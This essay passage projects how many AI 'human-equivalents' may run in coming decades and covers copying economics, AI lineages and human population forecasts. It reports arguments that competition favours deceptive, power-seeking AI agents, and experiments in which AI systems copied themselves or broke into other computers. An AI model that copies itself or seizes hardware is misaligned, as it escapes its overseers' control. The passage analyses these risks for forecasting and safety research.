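An estimate for one year becomes a projection when we add a growth rate. If a population starts at N₀ and multiplies by g every year, then after t years it is

N(t) = N₀ × g^t

and it matches a human population of size H after ln(H ÷ N₀) ÷ ln(g) years.

A convenient starting figure is the 22 million human-equivalents in 2030 that the brain anchor gave in the previous section. It comes from *Counting AGIs*, an essay from one of BlueDot Impact's courses on AI safety. With H at 8.5 billion, three growth rates give these projections:

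| Growth per year | 2035 | 2040 | Passes the human population after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 167 million | 1.3 billion | about 15 years |
| 2-fold | 704 million | 23 billion | about 9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.1 billion | 210 billion | about 6.5 years |

These projections are not evidence for any particular growth rate, but they show that the starting figure matters less when growth is faster. If the true 2030 population is 2.2 million, the crossing comes 5.7 years later at 1.5-fold growth and 2.5 years later at 2.5-fold growth.

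### Can the growth last?

Current rates are higher than any in the table. If inference capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, the rate given in the previous section, 22 million human-equivalents in 2030 would become 4.5 trillion in 2040, or about 500 per person.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that compute, investment, hardware and energy can probably all keep growing exponentially until 2030. After that, the institute expects a sharp slowdown. In the median scenario of its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), spending on the largest training cluster triples every year to reach $200 billion in 2030, then grows only 20% a year as power and chips run short. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion in 2030, and growth then falls to 30% a year. Epoch AI had already lowered its investment figures because the first versions implied an unreasonable demand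 for electricity.

These figures are for training clusters, but the chips that run models need the same factories and power stations. If spending on inference also grows by 20% a year after 2030, each dollar would have to buy 25% more AI work every year to reach 1.5-fold annual growth, 67% more for 2-fold growth and 108% more for 2.5-fold growth. The cost of a fixed level of performance has recently been falling much faster than that. But operators have spent part of the savings on bigger models and longer answers, so the number of AI workers per dollar has grown more slowly.

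*Counting AGIs* extends an earlier Epoch AI projection to 2040. The largest feasible training run grows from 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 to 6.5 × 10^30 in 2040, limited first by electricity and from 2038 by a shortage of training data. On the brain anchor, that implies about 750 million human-equivalents in 2040. Growth averages 1.42-fold a year, below the slowest rate in the table, and falls from about 1.6-fold at the start to under 1.2-fold at the end. The number of human-equivalents may grow faster than this, because people can still buy chips to run existing models when training data is scarce.

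Growth could also stop. *Counting AGIs* describes an "AI coldsnap", in which capabilities reach roughly human level and stay there for years. The cause could be a technical plateau, a pause ordered by governments, a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips, developers' own safety commitments, or long preparation for the next training run. After such a war, the population might still be 22 million in 2040, or lower as chips wear out. In a technical plateau, factories would keep making chips, so the population could keep growing even though the models didn't improve.

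The starting population also depends on when capable systems arrive. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson's calculation for a system that takes 10^36 FLOP to train, millions of times more than a 2030 training run. By the time the world had enough compute to train it, a tenth of a year's compute could run about 3 trillion copies. So a forecaster who expects human-level AI to arrive later should usually expect a larger starting population.

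### The wage argument

Mogensen, Saad and Butlin think the number of digital minds could grow very quickly if there are incentives to build them. They quote a 2022 paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expect exponential or faster growth until other constraints limit it.

The argument predates language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, takes it from the economist Robin Hanson and applies it to emulations, or ems, which are working software copies of particular human brains. It has three premises:

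- Copying a trained worker costs almost nothing, so another worker costs only the hardware it runs on.
- Anyone who can pay for the hardware may make a copy.
- Copies do the same work equally well, so employers hire the cheapest.

As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can make money by starting another one. Each new copy lowers pay slightly and raises the rent on hardware, and the copying stops when pay equals rent. An em would then earn just enough to pay for its own hardware. For a language model, which earns no wages, "pay" means the price an operator can charge for its work.

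The number of copies this produces depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is constant, cutting the price of labour from w₁ to w₂ multiplies the amount demanded by (w₁ ÷ w₂) raised to the power of the elasticity. In this example, the price falls from $40 an hour in pay to $2 an hour in running costs. The last column adds a licence fee of $8 an hour, charged by the model's owner.

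| Elasticity | Labour demanded at $2 | Total spending at $2 | Labour demanded at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 times as much | falls 78% | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 20 times as much | unchanged | 4 times as much |
| 2 | 400 times as much | 20 times as high | 16 times as much |

An occupation with a million workers could therefore end up with anywhere from 2 million to 400 million human-equivalents. Economists usually estimate elasticities from much smaller price changes, which are a poor guide to a twentyfold fall. The elasticity probably wouldn't stay constant as the price fell. People need only so many tax returns, however cheap they are, but they might keep finding uses for more software.

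Model weights are cheap to copy, but the chips needed to run them are expensive to make. If buyers want 400 times as much AI labour at $2 but the chips can supply only 50 times as much, the price settles at about $5.70, assuming a demand elasticity of 2. The extra $3.70 goes to the chips' owners. The number of AI copies running can then grow only as fast as factories can build hardware.

The premise that anyone may copy a model is false for most of the best-known ones, whose developers keep the weights on servers they control. The owner of the only capable model wouldn't let the price fall to $2. With an elasticity of 2, the most profitable price is twice the running cost, or $4, and buyers want 100 times as much labour instead of 400 times. With an elasticity of 1 or less, every price cut lowers the owner's profit, so the owner would charge just under the $40 that a person costs. Total employment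 would then hardly rise, though AI systems could still take over the existing work.

Shulman noted that somebody has to pay for improving ems, but an improved em that copied itself freely would soon drive its own wages down to subsistence and capture little of the improvement's value. He suggested that a lineage of ems with shared values could limit its own copying to keep profits up, without needing courts to enforce a licence. Today's developers get the same result by not releasing their models' weights.

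Competition limits what a model's owner can charge. If anyone can download a rival model that does the same job for $6 an hour, the owner of the better one can't charge much more than $6. Owners could also lose control of their models through theft. Shulman expected unprecedented incentives for piracy, since em labour would be a larger share of business costs than any software is today.

Governments could also limit copying. Shulman doubted that national limits would last, because he assumed an em economy that might double every few weeks. A country that allowed unlimited copying would then gain an overwhelming lead within a year, and other countries would have to follow or submit. At the growth rates projected above, such a lead would take years to build, which leaves more time for an international agreement.

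Copies of AI systems compete with each other, but they don't yet compete with people on every task. Denain and colleagues warn against reading their count of digital workers as a count of jobs about to disappear. A million extra copies put no pressure on pay for tasks that AI systems can't yet do, and cheaper AI labour may even raise demand for the people who do them.

The wage argument seems sound as a reason to expect more copies, since a price well above running cost attracts them unless somebody can keep them out. It is much weaker for estimating how many, because the increase ranges from almost none to 400-fold depending on who owns the models and how much buyers want.

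### Natural selection or domestication

If pay does fall to running cost, Shulman points out, a slightly more productive lineage could outbid the others for hardware, and the losers could no longer afford to run. A lineage that starts with 1% of the hardware and gains 10% on its rivals with every round of copying will hold half of the hardware after 48 rounds. That takes 1,200 years if a round lasts as long as a human generation, and four years if it lasts a month.

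Shulman argues that the winners would be what he calls superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members are willing to be deleted for the good of the group. Such a group could save an em at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks under an hour. Most language models already work partly like this, since each new conversation starts from the same saved weights. A superorganism could also try different training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest.

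He also reports a darker prediction from Bostrom's 2004 paper on the future of human evolution. Unrestrained competition among ems could largely eliminate happiness, humour and even conscious experience, because lineages without them might do the same work with fewer resources.

Hanson thinks Shulman overrates shared values. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he objects that copies assigned to different jobs will adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn back into one mind. A single all-round em would lose to specialists at each job. He also argues that contracts could achieve most of the gains from shared values. Even without being devoted to the group, an em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

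Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the evolutionary argument to AI systems in general. Natural selection needs variation, a way for traits to persist across generations, and differences in how well variants spread. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt them to different tasks and copy whichever do best. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than a rival company's agent told never to break the law. Hendrycks thinks the less scrupulous agents will usually win, so the population will drift towards deception and power-seeking even if some developers build well-behaved systems.

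He adds that evolution depends on the number of generations, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years would mean one every two and a half seconds. This may be possible for future systems that rewrite themselves, but it doesn't describe current ones well. Starting another instance of the same weights adds no variation. A new variant requires at least a new prompt or some further training, and a new lineage usually takes months of training.

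A more basic objection is that AI models don't decide how many copies of themselves to make. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents steer it, and that developers and customers can choose traits such as docility and obedience. So even a highly competitive market needn't produce selfish machines. They do accept Hendrycks' conclusion for AI systems that have "gone feral" and reproduce without human control.

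But breeders don't always get what they want. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels defend the warning about "evolvable AI" that they published in April 2026. They point out that developers have to judge complex systems by how they behave in tests, which can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the invented fleet in the first section, which started 72 million instances a day, would have more than 20,000 failures a day.

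Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this behavior is not yet a result of evolution. Once people noticed a feral population, it would also need to hold on to its hardware. On the brain anchor, 1% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would support about 160,000 human-equivalents, so a feral population that captured that share would at first be small compared with the domesticated population.

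The domestication view currently describes the population better, though Müller and colleagues are right that it doesn't guarantee safety. It is less clear what would show that the view no longer held. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell human-controlled breeding apart from an open ecosystem. For population forecasts, one useful measure would be the share of running instances that no identifiable person or company pays for.

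### Turnover

Because operators choose which models to run, they can also replace nearly the whole population without changing its size. The invented fleet turns over 144 times a day, but each new instance runs on the same model as the last, so the fleet's character changes little until the operator switches to a new model.

Growth makes a population young even if nobody retires a model. Suppose all new capacity runs the newest model and existing capacity never switches. In a population that doubles every year, half of the human-equivalents would run on models adopted within the past year. The median time since adoption would be 20 months at 1.5-fold annual growth, 9 months at 2.5-fold and under 7 months at 3.4-fold, compared with a median age of about 31 years in the human population.

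Existing capacity does switch to newer models, so the real population is even younger. If half of an old model's remaining work moves to its successor every month, the old model has 12.5% of its original work left after three months and 1.6% after six. The operator can then retire it, even if it did all the work six months earlier.

Demographers can forecast the human population of 2040 fairly well because most of the people who will be alive then have already been born, but almost none of the models that will be running in 2040 exist yet. A projection could be right about their number and still be badly wrong about what they are like.

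The number of models at the frontier also grows quickly. The first model known to Epoch AI to have used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating existing trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027.

A model with a new name may descend from an older one. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. If a company moved its entire AI workforce from V3 to R1, every worker would be replaced, but a flaw from the training the two models share could remain.

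### The effective number of lineages

The number of lineages in use is a poor measure of diversity, since one may do nearly all the work. A better measure is the effective number of lineages:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σs²

Here s is each lineage's share of all human-equivalents, and Σ means adding up the squares for all lineages. Ecologists use the same formula for species. If four lineages have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the squares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the effective number is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. The 0.30 is also the probability that two randomly chosen human-equivalents come from the same lineage. The formula doesn't include the number of instances, so the result is the same for a thousand instances as for a trillion.

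Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 give a rough idea of how many large lineages there could be. In them, 3, 11 or 56 notable models have more than a tenth of the largest run's training compute. If all the models in a scenario had equal shares, these would also be the effective numbers. If instead each model had twice the share of the next most popular one, the effective numbers would be 2.3, 3.0 and 3.0. Going from 11 models to 56 barely changes the effective number because the 45 extra models have tiny shares.

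Lineages may also multiply much more slowly than instances. Epoch AI's median scenario assumes that the number of models near the frontier keeps growing by 11% a year, a trend Epoch AI calls weak. If that growth continued after 2030, there would be about 31 such models in 2040. If the AI population doubled every year, the average lineage would grow from 2 million human-equivalents in 2030 to more than 700 million in 2040.

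Developers can make a lawyer and an engineer by fine-tuning the same model, so an economy with the many specialists Hanson describes could still have few lineages. The effective number can also overstate diversity, because separate lineages may have been trained on much the same text or on each other's answers.

Members of a lineage can fail together as well as retire together. Suppose each human-equivalent has a probability p of making some serious error on a given day. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two members of one lineage, and assume that different lineages err independently. In a very large population, the standard deviation of the fraction that errs is

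√(p × (1 − p) × ρ ÷ effective number)

With p at 1% and an effective number of 3.3, the standard deviation is 5.4 percentage points if the correlation is 1 and 1.7 points if it is 0.1. If 22 million human-equivalents all erred independently, it would be about 0.002 points. Adding more instances doesn't reduce the standard deviation, but raising the effective number to 40 would cut it from 5.4 points to 1.6 at a correlation of 1.

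The right value of ρ depends on the kind of error. If agents working on different documents misread them, their errors will be nearly independent even if the agents share a model. If a sentence makes a model ignore its instructions, and somebody posts that sentence on a popular website, every instance that reads it may fail on the same day. Forecasters therefore need separate estimates of ρ for everyday mistakes and for failures with a shared trigger.

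Short lives probably keep copies' behavior highly correlated. An agent that runs for months builds up its own notes and memories and may come to act differently from other copies, while an instance restarted from saved weights every ten minutes has no time to diverge. Shulman's superorganisms would delete their members early to stop their values from drifting apart. He noted that a government could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with such copies, all with identical loyalties, and use them either to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

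Different lineages could serve as checks on each other. Shulman imagines two hostile countries, each governed by copies from its own lineage, that want to enforce a treaty on dangerous technology. Teams with copies from both lineages would inspect each country, and any member could report a violation. This works only if the lineages are independent. If both learned from the same data or from each other's outputs, they might overlook the same violation.

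## Projecting the human population alongside

The crossing dates in the previous section are based on a human population of 8.5 billion. With 7 billion, they would come less than six months earlier, so forecasts of the ratio of AI systems to people hardly depend on the size of the human population. But AI could change that population by altering how many children people have, how long they live or where they move.

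Demographers project human populations with the cohort-component method, which applies the balancing equation separately to each age and sex. Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 30. If 0.1% of them die during the year and 1,000 more arrive than leave, the country will have 100,900 women aged 31 a year later. If women aged 30 average 0.1 births a year, they also add about 10,000 babies. The demographer repeats this for every age, adds up the births, and starts the following year from the new totals.

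Adding up the birth rates at all ages gives the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. At 1.4, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the last. The great-grandchildren's generation is then 30% of the original size, compared with 11% at a rate of 1.0.

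A very crude version of the method needs only three age groups. In 2024 there were roughly 4 billion people under 30, 3 billion aged 30 to 59, and 1.2 billion older than that. Every 30 years, everyone moves up a group, and a new generation arrives whose size depends on the fertility rate. If deaths keep the oldest group at two-thirds of the size of the group that moved into it, the world population in billions is:

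| Children per woman from 2024 | 2054 | 2084 | 2114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 1.8 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 1.4 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 1.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

Even at 1.4 children per woman, the population is larger in 2054 than in 2024, because the large group now under 30 has yet to grow old. Demographers call this momentum, and it delays most of the effect of any change in births.

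### Projections without AI

The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) publishes the standard projection, *World Population Prospects 2024*. It projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier.

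The 2024 edition is still the latest, and the UN Population Division still listed it as its flagship report in October 2026. *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), from the campaign group The Overpopulation Project, reports that the UN has postponed the next revision from July 2026 to 2027, partly because of aid cuts.

*Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes the extension of the cohort-component method that produces the probabilities. It replaces the single best guess for each country's fertility and life expectancy with statistical models fitted to past data. A computer draws many possible futures from these models, runs the cohort-component calculation on each, and reports the range that contains, say, 95% of the results.

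Recent births suggest that the UN's central projection is too high. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts world fertility at 2.2 births per woman in 2025. China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people that year, between the 6.2 in the UN's central projection and the 4.7 in its low-fertility scenario. In the low-fertility scenario, the world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100.

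Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University expect something similar, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report. They studied 236 countries and think world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. If the trend continues, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion by 2056. Forecasts that leave out AI can therefore differ by about 3 billion people in 2100, and small AI effects would be hard to distinguish from that variation.

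The range is much wider by 2300. *Probabilistic population forecasting* (Raftery and Ševčíková, 2023) extends the UN's method that far, supplementing the statistics with expert judgement. The median forecast is 7.5 billion people, with a likely range of 2 to 26 billion, as reported in *Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater, 2023).

IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a newer study by Samir KC, a demographer at the Austrian research institute. His central scenario has 4.2 billion people in 2300, and his four scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The largest projected population is 16 times the smallest in 2300, compared with 1.6 times in 2100. KC doesn't assign probabilities to his scenarios, so his range doesn't mean the same thing as Raftery and Ševčíková's.

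Small differences in fertility produce most of this spread. In KC's central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman, with variants at 1.5 and 2.0. If a generation lasts 30 years, a population at 2.0 would be nearly seven times as large after 200 years as one at 1.5. *Long-term population projections* notes that countries whose fertility falls below replacement have almost always stayed there. This is a good reason to doubt that fertility will recover on its own, though most of those countries have had low fertility for only a few decades.

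### Births and work

The best evidence on automation and births concerns industrial robots. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, compared 741 local labour markets in the United States from 2005 to 2016. Some areas were more exposed because they had long specialised in industries that later adopted many robots. To separate the effect of robots from other American trends, the economists used robot adoption in European industries to predict adoption in the same industries in the United States.

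In areas one standard deviation more exposed to robots, the income gap between men and women was 4.2% smaller, because men lost more work and pay. Divorces were 9% higher and cohabitation was 10% higher. Births among married women fell 12% and births among unmarried women rose 15%, with no change in overall fertility. The two changes in births nearly cancel out, with a net change of about −1% if 60% of births are to married women.

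AI could still change births, for two reasons. Robots mostly replaced men's factory work, while AI systems that do office work might reduce women's earnings more than men's. The study also compares areas with each other, so it can't detect a change that affects all of them equally, such as workers everywhere putting off having children because they fear AI will take their jobs.

Postponing births lowers the measured fertility rate even when people eventually have as many children as they wanted. If every woman has two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year every year, the measured rate is about 1.8. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* models how robots affect the age at which women have their first child. In its simulations, changes in the cost of having children matter much more than uncertainty about jobs, and the shifts in timing go along with changes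 in childlessness among women with medium or high education. Some of these women may never have the children they postponed. After recessions, couples catch up on some of the births they delayed, as Anelli and colleagues point out, but workers whom robots displace permanently may have no recovery to wait for.

### Would abundance mean more children?

AI could also raise fertility by making people richer, giving them more free time and making childcare cheaper. Anelli and colleagues cite as precedents the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s, which increased births within marriage, and a more recent fracking boom, which also raised fertility. Both booms gave well-paid jobs to men without much education.

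But world fertility fell from 3.3 children per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, while average incomes rose. The economist Gary Becker's work on the family suggests why the two kinds of evidence differ. Extra income makes children more affordable, but higher wages also mean that parents lose more income when they take time off for childcare. Women's wages matter more for this loss because women still do most of the childcare. Another study that Anelli and colleagues cite finds that births rise when men's job prospects improve and fall slightly when women's do.

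So the effect of abundance may depend on how people receive it. If AI raises wages for those who still work, parents who stay at home give up more pay. If people get a generous income from investments or the state and few of them have jobs, having children costs much less in lost pay. This second case didn't occur in any of the booms, so applying their results to it is conjecture. Doing so also assumes that prospective parents get a share of the money, and Wood Mackenzie warns that automation could concentrate wealth among the owners of capital.

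The same uncertainty applies to housework. A robot that cooks and cleans would give parents more time for children, but they might spend it on something else. Research cited by Anelli and colleagues found that the spread of household appliances in the United States between 1930 and 1950 helped bring more women into paid work.

### Substitutes for human company

AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners, could lower fertility if they replace relationships that would have led to children. Suppose 30% of young adults use companions heavily, and a third of those users have no children as a result but would otherwise have had the average number. Fertility would fall by 10%, say from 1.8 to 1.62 children per woman. The third generation would then be 27% smaller than without companions.

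These numbers are guesses, and the effect could be zero if most heavy users would have stayed single anyway. Companions might help shy people practise for human relationships. Some surveys find that users are lonelier, but this doesn't show whether companions keep people from forming relationships, because loneliness may be why they started using companions.

Evidence that companions break up couples wouldn't be enough to show that they lower fertility either. In the robot study, divorce rose but overall fertility didn't fall, because births outside marriage made up the difference. A convincing study would have to follow users and similar non-users for years and record births as well as relationships. Until such a study exists, a forecaster should treat a 10% fall as a possible outcome to test rather than an estimate.

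### Longer lives and catastrophes

UN DESA expects life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. Amodei suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could speed up medical research enough to double the human lifespan to about 150 years. This is a conjecture, and new treatments would still need trials and take time to reach most of the world.

To see how much longevity could matter, consider the extreme case where nobody in the crude model above dies after 2054. With fertility at 1.4, the population is 11.6 billion in 2114 instead of 4.7 billion. So in the first few generations, ending death would affect population size more than any plausible change in births.

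But the population wouldn't grow forever if each generation were two-thirds the size of the last. The additions would keep shrinking, and the total would approach 14 billion. At 2.1 children per woman, it would grow by another 4 billion every 30 years without limit. Fertility therefore still determines whether the population levels off, though longer lives might also change how many children people have. A woman who could have children at 70 might postpone them for decades, or have a second family.

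AI could also raise mortality, for example through an engineered pandemic or a war. If a catastrophe in 2054 killed a tenth of the people in every age group and left birth rates and later death rates unchanged, the population at every later date would be a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. Lowering fertility from 1.8 to 1.4 children per woman has a larger effect, reducing the 2114 population in the table by 39%.

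A forecast is clearer if it reports the chance of extinction separately from the population expected if humanity survives. If there is a 5% chance of extinction and otherwise 7.7 billion people in 2114, the average is 7.3 billion, which matches neither outcome.

### Migration

Migration has no direct effect on the world total, but it can determine whether a country's population grows or shrinks. A country with 650,000 births, a million deaths and 300,000 more arrivals than departures in a year shrinks by 50,000 people. If AI systems took over enough jobs to halve net migration, it would shrink by 200,000.

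AI might instead increase migration, if richer countries wanted more nurses and builders than they could train. Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research said in *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, from the news agency dpa-AFX, that automation, AI and selective immigration could all help offset labour shortages. He was describing policy options rather than measuring how AI affects migration. More AI could mean fewer migrants if governments treat these options as alternatives, but both could grow if governments use all of them.

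Population change also affects AI adoption. Wood Mackenzie expects shrinking workforces to increase the incentive to invest in automation. Countries with low birth rates may therefore end up with more AI systems even if AI has no effect on births. A simple comparison between countries would then make it look as if AI had lowered birth rates.

### Adding AI to an official projection

According to UN DESA's *Focus on the Future of the Global Population*, the 2024 UN projections come with 12 additional scenarios that show how the results change under different assumptions. None of them is about AI. The UN's statistical models are based on past changes in fertility and life expectancy, and no past period had billions of capable AI systems.

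The UN is interested in AI partly as a way to count people. UN DESA's *United Nations expert consultation series on population, technology and research* (2025) summarises an October 2025 session on population data, where one speaker described using AI to find buildings in satellite images and estimate how many people live nearby.

A forecaster could reasonably leave AI out. The historical data already include the effects of contraception, household appliances and the internet, so the UN's intervals allow for some technological disruption. A forecaster who widens them for AI should add only the effects that go beyond those precedents, to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice.

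Billari, Graziani and Melilli (2012), in *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions*, ask experts what would happen to births, deaths and migration if a given scenario came true, and apply this method to Italy's official projections. The method would also suit scenarios involving AI. One group of experts could judge how likely each scenario is and demographers could estimate its consequences, so neither group would have to make judgments outside its field.

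Here is an invented example using the three-age-group model. All four scenarios have 1.8 children per woman and 9.4 billion people in 2054, and differ only after that:

| Scenario after 2054 | Children per woman | Population in 2114 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has little effect | 1.8 | 7.7 billion | 60% |
| Companions replace many couples | 1.4 | 6.1 billion | 20% |
| Abundance encourages families | 2.4 | 10.7 billion | 10% |
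| Medicine ends death | 1.8 | 14.9 billion | 10% |

The average is 8.4 billion, higher than if AI has little effect, even though the most likely effect of AI here is fewer births. The unlikely scenario in which medicine ends death raises the average. Increasing that scenario's probability from 10% to 20%, and lowering the first row's by the same amount, would add 700 million people to the average. Nobody can distinguish 10% from 20% with much confidence, so a forecaster should publish the rows separately, round the populations to the nearest billion, and let readers substitute their own probabilities.

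## Deriving a whole society from one premise

The projections above extend one quantity at a time. In scenario derivation, which is more ambitious, a forecaster changes one fact about the world, assumes that accepted social science still holds, and works out what the rest of society would look like. The fullest example is *The Age of Em* (2016), in which Robin Hanson derives the cities, jobs, families and even the swear words of a society of ems.

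In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* on aleph.se, researcher Anders Sandberg quotes Hanson's account of his method. Hanson sets his assumptions, collects arguments about what should go along with them, and combines the results into one consistent picture. He picks the most likely option when there clearly is one, and tends to pick the easiest to analyse when several seem about equally likely. Professional futurists usually write several short scenarios instead, to cover a range of outcomes.

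Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. But he expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures where his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of all futures. If the analysis is useful only where the assumptions hold, he seems to have given them about a one in three chance.

### The premise and its consequences

The premise is that people will learn to scan a human brain and run it as software before they can build human-level AI any other way. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), which set out the core of the argument 22 years before the book, compares this to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can do that without understanding how the program works. Similarly, someone with a good enough model of each synapse or brain cell could copy a brain without knowing how the parts produce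 thought.

Hanson expected ems to come first because designing intelligence from scratch looked so hard. In a talk with the same title as the book, he said that AI researchers with 20 years' experience typically told him they had seen 5–10% of the progress needed to reach human abilities. At that rate, reaching them would take two to four centuries in total. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), objected that surveys of hundreds of AI researchers gave estimates of less than 50 years. He also pointed out that Hanson put ems about a century away, apparently without asking any neuroscientists. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) found this the most uncertain part of the scenario.

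Events since then favour the critics, because language models already do some professional work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Sandberg relays Hanson's defence of studying ems even if they were the less likely route in aleph.se's *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*. Perhaps 100 times as many people worked on ordinary AI, but it was probably not 100 times as likely. Ems are also easier to reason about, because we know a lot about how people behave and very little about how an unbuilt AI would.

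Most of Hanson's results start from the fact that people can copy, save and speed up software. An employer who needs a thousand programmers can copy the best one a thousand times. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Hanson said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. In 1994 he had thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost all jobs, because the earliest ems would have a head start in experience.

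All the copies of one person would form a clan, which Hanson considers a natural unit for finance, law and political representation. For example, lenders could refuse credit to a whole clan after one copy deliberately defaulted, so copies would have a reason to keep each other honest.

Unlimited copying also pushes pay down to about the cost of hardware, by the earlier wage argument, so ems spend most of their time working. They can retire cheaply by slowing down. In Alexander's example, running an em at human speed costs $100 a year in hardware. An em with $10 in savings, earning 1% interest, could run forever at a thousandth of that speed, though it would experience only about a week every 20 years.

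A typical working em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human. In 1994, Hanson estimated 260 times, based on the physics of how fast small bodies can move. A body 7 millimetres tall, about 1/260 of human height, can move its limbs about 260 times as fast, so its brain should think that much faster to keep up.

Humans couldn't compete with such workers and would all have to retire. But they would start out owning the land, shares and patents of the em economy, and their investments would grow with it. If the economy doubled every month and an investment kept pace, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Humans who owned nothing would be "likely to starve", a phrase that *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017) quotes from the book.

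### Three inferences in detail

Most ems would be temporary copies, which Hanson calls spurs. He expects many of them to last only about an hour, for these reasons:

1. A person's mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest, so an hour's work needs a break of about six minutes (studies of human workers).
2. Ems tire in the same way, because they are copies of whole brains (the premise).
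3. Running a fresh copy of a rested em costs no more than running the tired one, so an employer saves money by replacing it instead of paying for its breaks and sleep (economics).
4. The fresh copy remembers nothing of what the tired one did, so the trick works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier ones (how software works).
5. Some people would mind being deleted less than others, and employers would mostly copy those people (economics).

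This derivation depends heavily on human fatigue, which will matter when we replace ems with other software. It doesn't use physics or any comparison with farming societies.

The argument for a few dense cities starts with the speed of signals in optical fibre, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Two ems 30 kilometres apart wait 0.3 milliseconds for a reply, which feels like 0.3 seconds to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. Between New York and Los Angeles, the wait feels like 40 seconds or more. Fast ems who work together therefore need to run on hardware in the same city.

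Hanson then relies on economics. Firms gain from being near each other, and traffic congestion is one of the main limits on city growth. Ems who meet in virtual reality cause little traffic, so he expects their cities to grow much larger. The last step is physics again, because computers turn electricity into heat. Hanson calculated in 1994 that a 7-millimetre em would use about 16 watts. He imagined billions of them in one high-rise building, where each billion would give off 16 gigawatts of heat.

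The first step works only for fast ems. Ems running at human speed would hardly notice a 40-millisecond delay, so two of them could work together from opposite coasts.

The argument for monthly doubling is the one that uses farming societies:

1. Production needs both machines and workers. Today factories can add machines quickly but not workers, so extra machines become less and less useful (economics).
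2. In an em economy, factories can also make the hardware that a new worker runs on (the premise).
3. The economy can then double about as fast as factories can reproduce their own equipment. Machine shops take one to three months to make machines worth as much as the ones they contain (economics and engineering).
4. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. A third jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month (analogy with farming and industry).

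Hanson settles on an economy that doubles every month, compared with about every 15 years today. The third and fourth steps, the historical pattern and the factory estimate, support each other, but neither is strong. The historical pattern consists of only two jumps, and the factory estimate assumes that no essential part takes much longer to make than the rest. Hanson cites a 3D printer that could print half of its own parts in three days, and calculates that it could copy itself in five weeks if the other half took ten times as long to make. But if one essential part took a year to make, the copy would take at least a year.

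### Disputed steps

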